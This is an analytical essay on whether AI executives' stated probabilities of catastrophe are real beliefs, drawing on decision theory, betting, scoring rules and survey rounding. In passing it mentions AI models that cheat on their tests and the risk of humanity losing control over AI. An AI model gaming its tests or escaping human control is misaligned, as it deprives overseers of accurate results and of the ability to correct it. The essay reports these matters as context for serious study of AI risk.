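# Inferring AI executives' beliefs about catastrophic risk from their conduct: separating belief from values and incentives

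## What AI executives have said about catastrophe, and the argument from their conduct

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, called frontier systems. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google DeepMind; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Leaders of all four have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. Some have given a percentage, which insiders call a p(doom), for "probability of doom". But as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out, speakers don't agree on what doom includes. Some mean literal extinction, while others count the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

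The companies have kept building throughout. For years, mainly specialists found this odd. Then in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how lawmakers, investors and many ordinary people then began to ask why anyone would race toward a technology that its own builders think could destroy us. Common answers are that the builders don't really think so, or that they do and are reckless.

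### The record

The statements come from different settings. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the earliest on his personal blog nearly a year before OpenAI existed. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late-2024 review of technology executives' statements on the subject, presents it alongside his later, more optimistic remarks. The joint statement of May 2023 is one sentence long, and Fortune (2026) lists Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, among its signatories.

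Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his percentages when interviewers asked. At a conference in Utah, a journalist asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, and Oreskovic (2023) recorded his reply in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. The range quoted most often, 10 to 25 percent, dates from a few months later, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes him as on the record with it. At a summit in Washington in 2025, an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated, and Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports his answer.

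Musk has given the same range at least twice, first at the Abundance Summit (IBTimes UK, *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care*) and then at an investment conference in Riyadh. When he spoke in Riyadh, he was raising billions of dollars for xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, declined to give a number in a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Altman also declined when a reporter for the celebrity news site TMZ stopped him on Capitol Hill (*OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026).

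| Date | Speaker | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Obsolete |
| May 2023 | Joint statement | The world should treat reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, along with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics | Obsolete |
| July 2023 | Amodei | "there's a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" | Oreskovic |
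| October 2023 | Amodei | 10 to 25 percent | Axios |
| Autumn 2023 | Altman | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Obsolete |
| Early 2024 | Musk | 10 to 20 percent; "some chance that it will end humanity" | IBTimes UK |
| October 2024 | Musk | "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad" | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| July 2025 | Hassabis | No number; "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible" | Lex Fridman Podcast |
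| September 2025 | Amodei | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Axios |
| July 2026 | Altman | No number and no range; "very low" | TMZ |

The wording is loose. Amodei's "really, really badly" may take in more than catastrophe in the strict sense, and so may Musk's "goes bad".

Hassabis and Altman declined to give a number in different ways. Hassabis told Fridman that a number would imply a precision nobody has. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* paraphrases him as saying earlier, on the podcast Hard Fork, that it is nonsense to put a probability on the risk when experts as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about it. Altman joked that anyone with an exact figure must be better than he is at statistics or at seeing the future. But his "very low" is also an estimate, though a vague one, and it differs greatly from what he wrote in 2015.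 Any puzzle about conduct is therefore strongest for Amodei and Musk, weaker for Hassabis, and weakest for Altman, given what he says now.

Many other technology executives see little or no risk, so for them there is no puzzle. When Obsolete reviewed the heads of the largest technology firms, Musk was the only current one who had explicitly said that AI threatens human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, told a reporter that the technology had never worried him. Sundar Pichai of Google has since become somewhat more worried. In 2025 he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high," though he expected humanity to rally as the danger grew. Executives who put the risk at 20 percent and executives who put it near zero are all investing heavily in AI,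 which is a first hint that observers may not be able to infer much about an executive's estimate of the risk from the investment.

### Credence and expected utility

In decision theory, a credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. On the standard account, a rational person picks the act with the highest expected utility.

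Suppose a traveler is buying a train ticket home from a meeting. A $40 ticket is valid for one train only, and a $60 ticket is valid all evening. If she buys the $40 ticket and the meeting overruns, she will have to buy another for $100. If she thinks an overrun is 25 percent likely, the $40 ticket will cost her $65 on average ($40 plus a quarter of $100), so the $60 ticket is the better choice. If she thinks an overrun is only 10 percent likely, the average falls to $50 and the $40 ticket is better. The two tickets break even at 20 percent.

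Suppose instead that she has a friend in town she would happily stay with overnight, and that the fare the next morning is $30. She still thinks the meeting has a 25 percent chance of running over, but the cheap ticket now costs $47.50 on average, so she buys it. A colleague who sees only the purchase can't tell whether she expects the meeting to end on time or doesn't much mind if it runs over.

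Dollars represent utility here, but utility generally covers whatever a person cares about, including other people's lives, so the sums can get very large. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses this reasoning to explain why he thinks mathematicians should work on AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive. Similarly, a 10 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 800 million expected deaths and a 25 percent chance to about two billion, not counting people who would otherwise have been born later. It is hard to imagine someone who believes these numbers going to work as usual.

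### The argument

That reaction, written out, is the argument from conduct:

1. Anyone who believed that developing AI carried a 10 to 25 percent risk of catastrophe would stop developing it.
2. The executives who state such a risk have not stopped.
3. So they do not believe it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Few people would dispute the second premise. Amodei did say "We need to slow down" in September 2026, in the interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, but slowing down is different from stopping. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the first premise is true.

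People usually support the argument from conduct with an airplane analogy. Axios asks whether you would board a plane at those odds, or build one and let others on. In a hypothetical from another Axios article, Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company still doesn't know how to make it safe. The analogy fairly conveys how large 10 percent is, but it is less useful as a guide to what someone who believed those odds would do. It assumes that the passenger gains little from this flight that a later one wouldn't provide, that grounding the plane removes the danger, and that Boeing can ground its own planes. An AI executive might dispute each of these assumptions about AI.

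The argument from conduct assumes that an executive who believed AI could cause a catastrophe would stop building it. This prediction is also easy to confuse with the moral claim that such a person ought to stop, which Current Affairs makes in the title of *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. The moral claim may be right, but it doesn't establish the prediction, because people often fail to do what they ought to do. A reader who is sure of the moral claim could just as well conclude that the executives believe the risk estimates they give and are behaving badly.

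### What the first premise takes for granted

For the prediction to hold, several other things have to be true of the executive besides the belief.

One assumption is that the executive cares more about avoiding catastrophe than about whatever success would bring, given the odds of each. Musk has said that he weighs them the other way. IBTimes UK quotes his view that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". Axios reports that he added a more personal consideration in July 2025, saying that even if AI wasn't going to be good, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hassabis also expects a great deal from AI. He told Fridman that, given problems like climate and aging, he would be really worried for humanity if he didn't know that something like AI was on its way. For someone who thinks like this, giving up AI would mean losing large benefits, which have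 to be weighed against the 800 million expected deaths.

The argument also assumes that stopping would make catastrophe less likely. Gowers's calculation multiplies lives by the *change* in probability that the mathematicians' work would bring about. An executive deciding whether to quit needs the same kind of number, which could be much smaller than 25 percent, and quitting could even raise the risk. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". If that is right, one company's exit would change who builds the technology, and perhaps how soon, but not whether it is built. Hassabis has said that the people who understand the stakes mostly want to be at the frontier, as he does, so they can influence how the technology develops and bring it safely into the world. These beliefs are convenient for the head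 of an AI company, which is a reason to check them carefully but doesn't make them false.

Lastly, the argument works only if the chief executive can stop the company, because it infers what the executive thinks from what the company does. Axios describes the leading firms as under pressure from shareholders and investors to build fast, and says stock market listings are likely to add to that pressure. Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would have no problem defying his investors if he needed to pause or halt development. If he is right, lack of control can't explain why OpenAI continues. But he was describing what he would do, and defying investors is much harder than promising to do so.

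The argument also rests on a simpler assumption, that people act on what they believe, and often they don't. That the companies carry on therefore shows at most that at least one of these claims is false: executives believe the risk is serious, they rank avoiding catastrophe above their other goals, they expect stopping to reduce the risk, they have the power to stop, and they act on their beliefs. The conclusion of the argument from conduct is that the first claim is false, but nothing in its premises justifies choosing that claim over the others.

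### Five explanations

Each item on that list, if false, gives a different account of why an executive who talks about catastrophe keeps building.

1. The executive disbelieves the stated figure, and the warnings do some other job, such as the sales pitch that Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, sees in them.
2. The executive believes the figure and also believes that catastrophe is less likely with their own firm at the frontier than without it.
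3. The executive believes the figure and holds values on which the possible gains are worth the risk.
4. The executive is self-deceived, having bent the belief to fit a wish to go on building, or having kept it away from the decisions it ought to affect.
5. The executive believes the figure and would stop, but does not control the firm.

There is decent evidence that the companies did not make up the danger for commercial reasons, which is the simplest version of the popular view that executives don't believe their own warnings. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, traces Amodei's concern to a long recorded discussion of superintelligence and strategy in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology. Altman's blog post also came before he had an AI company to promote. People with nothing to sell give figures of similar size. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580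 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

All this makes it likely that the worry began as a real one. It is weaker evidence of what a particular chief executive believes today, after years of running a company that depends on the answer. An employee at one of the AI companies, who claimed to have discussed the matter privately with basically everyone relevant, told Obsolete that it was usually "quite a genuine concern", but this is weak testimony because the source is anonymous and an insider. Ball's view may be more telling, since he is a critic with no reason to be kind. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry itself imposed the extinction story on the public and that it is time to challenge it, yet Ball thinks the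 industry's leading figures now seem to believe their own myth about the dangerous products of their genius.

Several explanations can also apply to the same person. A chief executive might put the risk at 25 percent, believe that their own company lowers it, believe this partly because they enjoy running the company, and face investors who would replace them if they changed their mind. Executives may also differ from one another. Musk, who has talked about wanting to be there to see it happen, seems quite different from the person Hassabis describes when he talks about stewardship, so an explanation that fits one of them may be wrong about the other.

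## Whether a stated percentage is a belief at all

An executive who states a percentage may have no credence behind it, though the argument from conduct treats the figure as a report of one, honest or feigned. Someone asked to guess the weight of a stranger's suitcase will name a figure, and an executive on a stage may produce a p(doom) in much the same way. Even people who think the danger is extreme suspect that this happens. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It), by the team behind Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, complains that many people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers "a bit like baseball cards".

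### Betting and scoring

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s tied credence to betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell it at 30 cents, your credence in rain is 30 percent. These prices have to obey the laws of probability, or you can be sold bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, if you would also pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry, a bookmaker can sell you both for $1.10. Exactly one will pay, so you lose 10 cents whatever the weather.

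On this account a credence doesn't need good grounds, so even a gut feeling counts if it sets the price. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Hinton is doubting the evidence behind the numbers, and a person can do that while still holding a credence.

A scoring rule does the same job without a bookmaker. The forecaster states a probability, waits, and receives a penalty that depends on what happens. Under the Brier score, in its simplest form, the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60 percent costs 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The rule is "proper", which means that a forecaster does best by being honest. If her credence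 is *q* and she reports *p*, her expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the penalty is smallest when *p* = *q*. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, penalizes overconfidence more heavily. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares to a gambler going bankrupt after betting everything on the wrong outcome.

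Neither method works for extinction. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless whatever its holder believes, because nobody will be left to collect. The first term of the Brier score formula drops out because the forecaster will not be around to suffer that penalty. The remaining term, (1 − *q*)*p*², is smallest at *p* = 0. A forecaster who cared only about her score should therefore report zero even if she thought extinction 90 percent likely.

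### Paying the pessimist first

A partial way around this is for the doubter to pay at the start. The economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of AI fanciful, made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

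In effect this is a loan that extinction would cancel. The debt doubles in 13 years, which works out at 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and Caplan himself regards the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. For Yudkowsky, whether it is a good deal depends on his credence *p* that the world will end in time. It also depends on his discount rate *d*, the yearly rate at which he gives less weight to later benefits and harms. Going by the money alone, he should accept if

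100 ≥ (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *d*)¹³

With a discount rate of zero, Yudkowsky needs a credence of at least 50 percent that the world will end for the bet to be worth taking. At 2 percent a year he needs about 35 percent, and at 4 percent about 17. Above 5.5 percent he should take the money even if he is sure that the world will survive. So an observer who knows only that he accepted can't work out what he believes. He also had a motive besides the money. The terms required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's unbroken record of winning bets so that the world would survive.

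Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that a second taker, Greg Colburn, received $250 and will owe an inflation-adjusted $500 at the same deadline, less than four years later. Someone with a credence of 25 percent should refuse these terms unless they discount the future by more than 10 percent a year, so an executive could believe Amodei's figure and still sensibly refuse. Caplan adds that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met one who claimed to do this. That is a reasonable challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030, but a borrower at 25 percent would still have a 75 percent chance of having to repay everything. The method works especially badly for the heads of AI companies, because cash now attracts only people who are short of it.

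### How loosely people use percentages

If bets can't settle the matter, observers have to rely on the percentages people state, which may not be meant as probabilities. Surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had produced suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. In two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) found that this excess appeared when the question was open-ended and disappeared when respondents had a scale with explicit options. Apparently some people say 50 as they would say "fifty-fifty", to mean that they have no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, warn that such answers are a problem for anyone who treats them as probabilities.

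Interviewers' questions are also open-ended. None of the executives answered 50, but smaller numbers may also express uncertainty among insiders. Axios reports that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Some researchers state their uncertainty openly. If Anyone Builds It quotes Jan Leike, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, accepting an interviewer's range of more than 10 and less than 90 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

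People also round the percentages they state. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey in which older people give the percent chance of many events. Some respondents rounded much more coarsely than others. Manski and Molinari proposed inferring each person's rounding habit from all of that person's answers, then reading every answer as an interval. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended this to seven waves of the survey between 2002 and 2014, with an average of 107 answers per respondent. About half the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale.

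They also found that 25 and 75 are more popular than other numbers ending in 5. When the survey asked for the chance of an economic depression in the next ten years, 25 and 75 made up 8.3 percent of responses, and the other eight numbers ending in 5 together made up 5.5 percent. Only about 1 percent of responses were not multiples of 5. Giustinelli and colleagues treat a respondent who only ever uses 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 as rounding to the nearest 25, so that person's "25 percent" could mean anything from 12.5 to 37.5. Amodei has also spoken of 10 and 20 percent, so he probably rounds more finely than that, though a handful of interview answers is weak evidence.

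Rough numbers can still be informative. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 into a few equal bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. They did this for all forecasters and separately for "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of performers each year.

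| Number of bins | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because they had little error to begin with. On average, they could reliably use about 11 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide. This suggests even very good forecasters gain little by distinguishing 20 percent from 25, but a good deal by distinguishing 5 from 25. However, they made these forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed, and they could learn from their results. Forecasting a single event that may be decades away is very different.

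Avoiding numbers also has dangers. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the plan had about a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Altman's "very low" could be misunderstood just as easily.

### What Amodei and Hinton were estimating

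In September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). Axios explained the term to readers as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity", but its post of the clip said the question was about the chance that AI "ends in disaster". Amodei's own phrase was "really, really badly", which matches neither wording, and he set no date.

The interview covered topics from white-collar jobs disappearing within five years to new models that cheat on their tests. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* gives 25 percent as the chance that AI "could threaten job losses and security risks". Further down, the article calls it a 25 percent chance of "AI dooming us all". Most people would think mass unemployment and a national security crisis are each much more likely than extinction, so the same credence can hardly fit all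 three.

A stated percentage depends heavily on which outcome it covers. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave separate figures for two outcomes within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. *If Anyone Builds It* lists them as 20 percent for most humans dying and 46 percent for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future". If Amodei meant something like the second outcome, and divided it in the same proportions as Christiano, his 25 percent would include only about an 11 percent chance of most people dying. We can't know whether he would divide it that way, but converting his answer into two billion expected deaths takes the narrowest reading, in which the whole 25 percent refers to everyone dying.

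Amodei also said that there was a "75% chance that things go really, really well". Added to his 25% for things going very badly, that makes 100%, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between. He presumably doesn't rule out a mediocre future, so he probably meant something like "three to one in favor" and used round numbers, as survey respondents also like to do.

A stated percentage can also reflect other people's opinions, as Hinton's does. He usually puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent. In 2024 he explained that he actually thinks it is more than 50 percent, but doesn't say so because other people think it is lower, and that he gets 10 to 20 percent by taking into account the opinions of everyone he knows. Both numbers can be sincere, since the higher one is his own impression of the arguments and the lower one is his estimate after deferring to others. If he does treat their disagreement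 as evidence, he should act on the lower number.

Deference can also push a number up. An executive whose own impression is 2 percent might say 10 percent out of respect for Hinton. If she hasn't fully absorbed the adjustment, she may still act as if the risk were 2 percent, even though she never lied. The short answers Amodei and Musk have given don't indicate whether their numbers are their own impressions or have been adjusted for other people's views.

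### Whether the numbers are too rough to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. One is to point to similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to derive the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they have data on thousands of small impacts and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

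That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whom to trust. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the true probability. The other does the same unless it is below some floor *ε*, such as 1 percent, in which case she reports *ε*. She is wrong about only a small fraction of events, and only slightly, so her average score is worse by roughly *ε*² under the logarithmic rule and *ε*³ under the Brier rule. Luck affects the scores far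 more than that, so an evaluator would need on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic rule and 1/*ε*⁶ under the Brier rule to tell the two apart with confidence. With a floor of 1 percent, that means about a hundred million forecasts and a trillion, respectively.

This objection is strong against anyone who claims to know that a risk is 1 percent and not one in a million, but much weaker against figures like Amodei's. With a floor of 25 percent, the same formulas call for a few hundred or a few thousand forecasts, so a habit of exaggerating on that scale would show up fairly quickly. But chief executives don't publish hundreds of forecasts, and even if one did, a good record on elections or chip prices would be weak evidence that their extinction estimates are reliable.

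Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a forecaster's belief may be a wide spread of probabilities rather than a single number. Suppose a forecaster finds three stories about AI equally plausible, and the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent in the first, 1 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. Her average is 17 percent, which is the right number to use in an expected utility calculation, but her median is 1 percent. She can honestly say "17 percent" in public and still feel, most of the time, that things will be fine.

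Their conclusion is about governments, which owe the public an explanation for restricting what people may do. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. So even if they are right that Amodei's number is a poor basis for a law, he might still believe it.

A rough credence can be enough to settle a choice, though an executive could still borrow their argument and say that the numbers are too rough to act on. The traveler should buy the flexible ticket if the chance of an overrun is above 20 percent. If she can say only that the chance is between 25 and 40 percent, she should still buy it, because it is the better choice at every point in that range. If her range is 10 to 25 percent, she could reasonably buy either ticket. Likewise, whether a range of 10 to 25 percent settles an executive's choice depends on the level of risk at which stopping becomes the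 better choice. *If Anyone Builds It* puts that level below 5 percent, which would make stopping the better choice across the whole range. If the level were 20 percent, the range would not settle the choice.

One reader, commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argued that uncertainty also weakens their own position. They assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

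A single percentage is less informative when the expert's evidence allows a wider range of probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so you might put the probability of rolling a star at one third. But the die could have between one and four stars, so your evidence allows anything from one sixth to two thirds. Lohn shows that an expert's 25 percent can conceal the same sort of ignorance. One expert might have solid evidence that the risk is 25 percent. Another might have almost no evidence, and the little they have might favor no catastrophe by three to one, so that nearly any level of risk remains plausible. The second expert's number gives hardly any guidance, and what they do will depend mostly on how they feel about acting in ignorance. Lohn suggests also asking experts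 how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. Amodei's answers to those questions would be more useful than another p(doom).

### Tests for a credence

A stated percentage counts as a credence only if the speaker can say what would count as the event happening, and by when. Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent for human extinction within a decade meets this standard. Amodei's 25 percent doesn't, although he might have defined the event if asked a follow-up question.

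The number should also be consistent with the person's related estimates. If Amodei puts the total risk at 25 percent, his figures for the separate routes to disaster, such as misuse of AI and loss of control over it, must add up to at least 25 percent. His figure for extinction alone can't be higher than the total, and his figure for a good outcome should be below 75 percent, since a middling outcome is also possible. Someone whose estimates fail this test may be sincere, but they don't yet have a settled number.

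Stability across settings is harder to check from outside. A person with a real credence should give about the same answer to the same question on a stage, in private and on an anonymous form. Amodei's public answers between 2023 and 2025 were fairly consistent, ranging from 10 to 25 percent. But he gave them all to interviewers, and the research on "fifty-fifty" shows that how a question is asked can by itself produce an answer. A change over several years wouldn't show that he lacked a real credence, since new evidence ought to change it.

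Lastly, the number has to make some difference to what the person chooses. If Amodei would act the same whether he thought the risk was 25 percent or 0.1 percent, then on Ramsey's account he doesn't have a credence of 25 percent, however firmly he says so. The difference can be less drastic than closing the company. At the same event as Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark said that Anthropic worries a lot about creating a monster. According to Windows Central, he gave this as the reason the company has invested so much in mechanistic interpretability, which is research into what goes on inside a model. If so, the fear affects at least how Anthropic spends its money. But a company might also fund that research to make its products more reliable, so an observer would also need to know what Anthropic's leaders want before treating the spending as a sign of what they believe.

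## Why choices do not reveal beliefs and goals together

An executive's decision to build depends on how likely she thinks catastrophe is and on how much she cares about avoiding it. An observer who tries to infer her credence from her decision alone faces what decision theorists call an identification problem. Even an unlimited number of observed choices usually would not settle what a person believes or wants.

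### One decision, two unknowns

Let *p* be the executive's credence that building will end in catastrophe. Let *B* be the gain, in her eyes, if all goes well, and *L* the loss if it doesn't, both measured against not building. She builds if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *B* gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *L*/*B* < 1

The term *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of catastrophe, so a credence of 25 percent means odds of one third. The ratio *L*/*B* is how bad catastrophe would be compared with how good success would be. When the executive builds, the observer learns that the product of these two numbers is below 1, but nothing about either number separately.

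Take three imaginary executives, Ruth, Omar and Ines.

| Executive | Credence in catastrophe | Odds | *L*/*B* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 25% | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Omar | 10% | 1/9 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Ines | about 3.2% | 1/30 | 10 | 1/3 |

All three build, and watching them for longer wouldn't necessarily help tell them apart. Suppose each comes to see catastrophe as three times as bad as before. The product rises to 1 for all three, so they reach the break-even point together. The same happens if a warning sign appears that is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Each should then triple their odds of catastrophe, which raises Ruth's credence to 50 percent, Omar's to 25 and Ines's to about 9, and again puts all three at break-even.

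The argument from conduct depends on assuming a value for *L*/*B*. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent won't build if *L*/*B* is above 3, and someone who puts it at 10 percent won't build if it is above 9. If you are sure that any sane person's *L*/*B* is at least 100, you will conclude that anyone who builds must put the risk below 1 percent. You may be right about some executives, but you had to assume that ratio because you can't infer it from their conduct.

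The inequality also assumes that not building removes the risk. If Ruth thinks a rival would build anyway, her expectations about the rival are a third unknown.

A change in conduct is just as ambiguous. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who fund malaria prevention because they think research on AI alignment has only a 0.001 percent chance of working. Later both switch to funding alignment. April switches because she now thinks the chance is 10 percent. Autumn still thinks it is 0.001 percent, but moral arguments have persuaded her to give more weight to the long-term future. An observer who sees only their donations can't tell whose beliefs changed and whose values did.

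### Savage's theorem and its hidden assumption

Even a long record of choices need not reveal what a person believes. To infer beliefs from choices, economists usually rely on a theorem that Leonard Savage proved in 1954. He considered acts whose prizes depend on the state of the world, and listed conditions that a consistent person's preferences among such acts should meet. Anyone who meets them chooses as if maximizing expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits all their choices if each prize is assigned the same utility in every state. Because the choices themselves don't establish that assumption, these probabilities may not be the person's credences.

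The way he writes the utilities requires a given prize to be worth the same to the person in every state. When its worth varies by state, the person has what theorists call state-dependent utility.

In an example from Tsakas (2023), *Belief identification by proxy*, a neurological disease has paralyzed a man, and nobody knows whether he will recover within the year. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If a dollar is worth as much to her whether or not he recovers, she must put his chance of recovery at 90 percent. But money may be worth more to her if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. Losing the premium would then matter more if he recovers, so she would be indifferent only if she thought recovery was less likely. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference means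 she puts his chance of recovery at 10 percent.

The same thing can happen with any set of choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the argument, which goes back to Jacques Drèze in the 1960s and which Edi Karni, among others, later developed. Let *P*(*s*) be a person's credence in state *s*, and *u*ₛ the utility that prizes have for her in that state. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states, of *P*(*s*) × *u*ₛ(prize). Now pick any other credences *Q*(*s*) you like, as long as they give every state some chance, and define new utilities

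*v*ₛ = *u*ₛ × *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*)

Then *Q*(*s*) × *v*ₛ equals *P*(*s*) × *u*ₛ in every state, because the *Q*(*s*) cancels. Every act therefore has the same expected utility as before, so a person with the new beliefs and utilities would make the same choice as the original person from any menu of acts.

Ruth and Omar are related in this way. Moving from her credence of 25 percent to his of 10 percent multiplies her loss by 2.5 (0.25/0.10) and her gain by about 0.83 (0.75/0.90). Her *L*/*B* therefore rises from 1 to 3, the same as Omar's.

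Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used currencies to illustrate the problem, and Baccelli gives a version of their example. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if a certain party wins an election and half a euro if it loses. A voter is equally happy to stake dollars on either result. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same value to her in both cases infers that she gives the party a 50 percent chance. An observer who assumes instead that a euro has the same value to her in both cases infers that she gives it a one-third chance. Her bets fit both inferences, so they cannot show which assumption is right.

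Savage's conditions exclude some kinds of state-dependence, such as a person preferring an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun. But they don't exclude the wife's case, because she prefers more money to less whatever happens to her husband, and only the strength of her preference varies. Tsakas points out that an observer can test whether a person ranks prizes in the same order in every state, but not whether the prizes are worth the same to her in each state. Karni concludes in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that nobody can test whether Savage's probabilities are a person's beliefs, even if her beliefs really are probabilities and she behaves exactly as Savage requires.

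Extinction is an extreme case. In Savage's theory, an event is "null" for a person if she doesn't care what any act would lead to in that event, which is usually read to mean that she gives the event no chance of happening. But bets on extinction are worthless to everyone, so extinction would count as null even for someone who is almost certain that it will happen.

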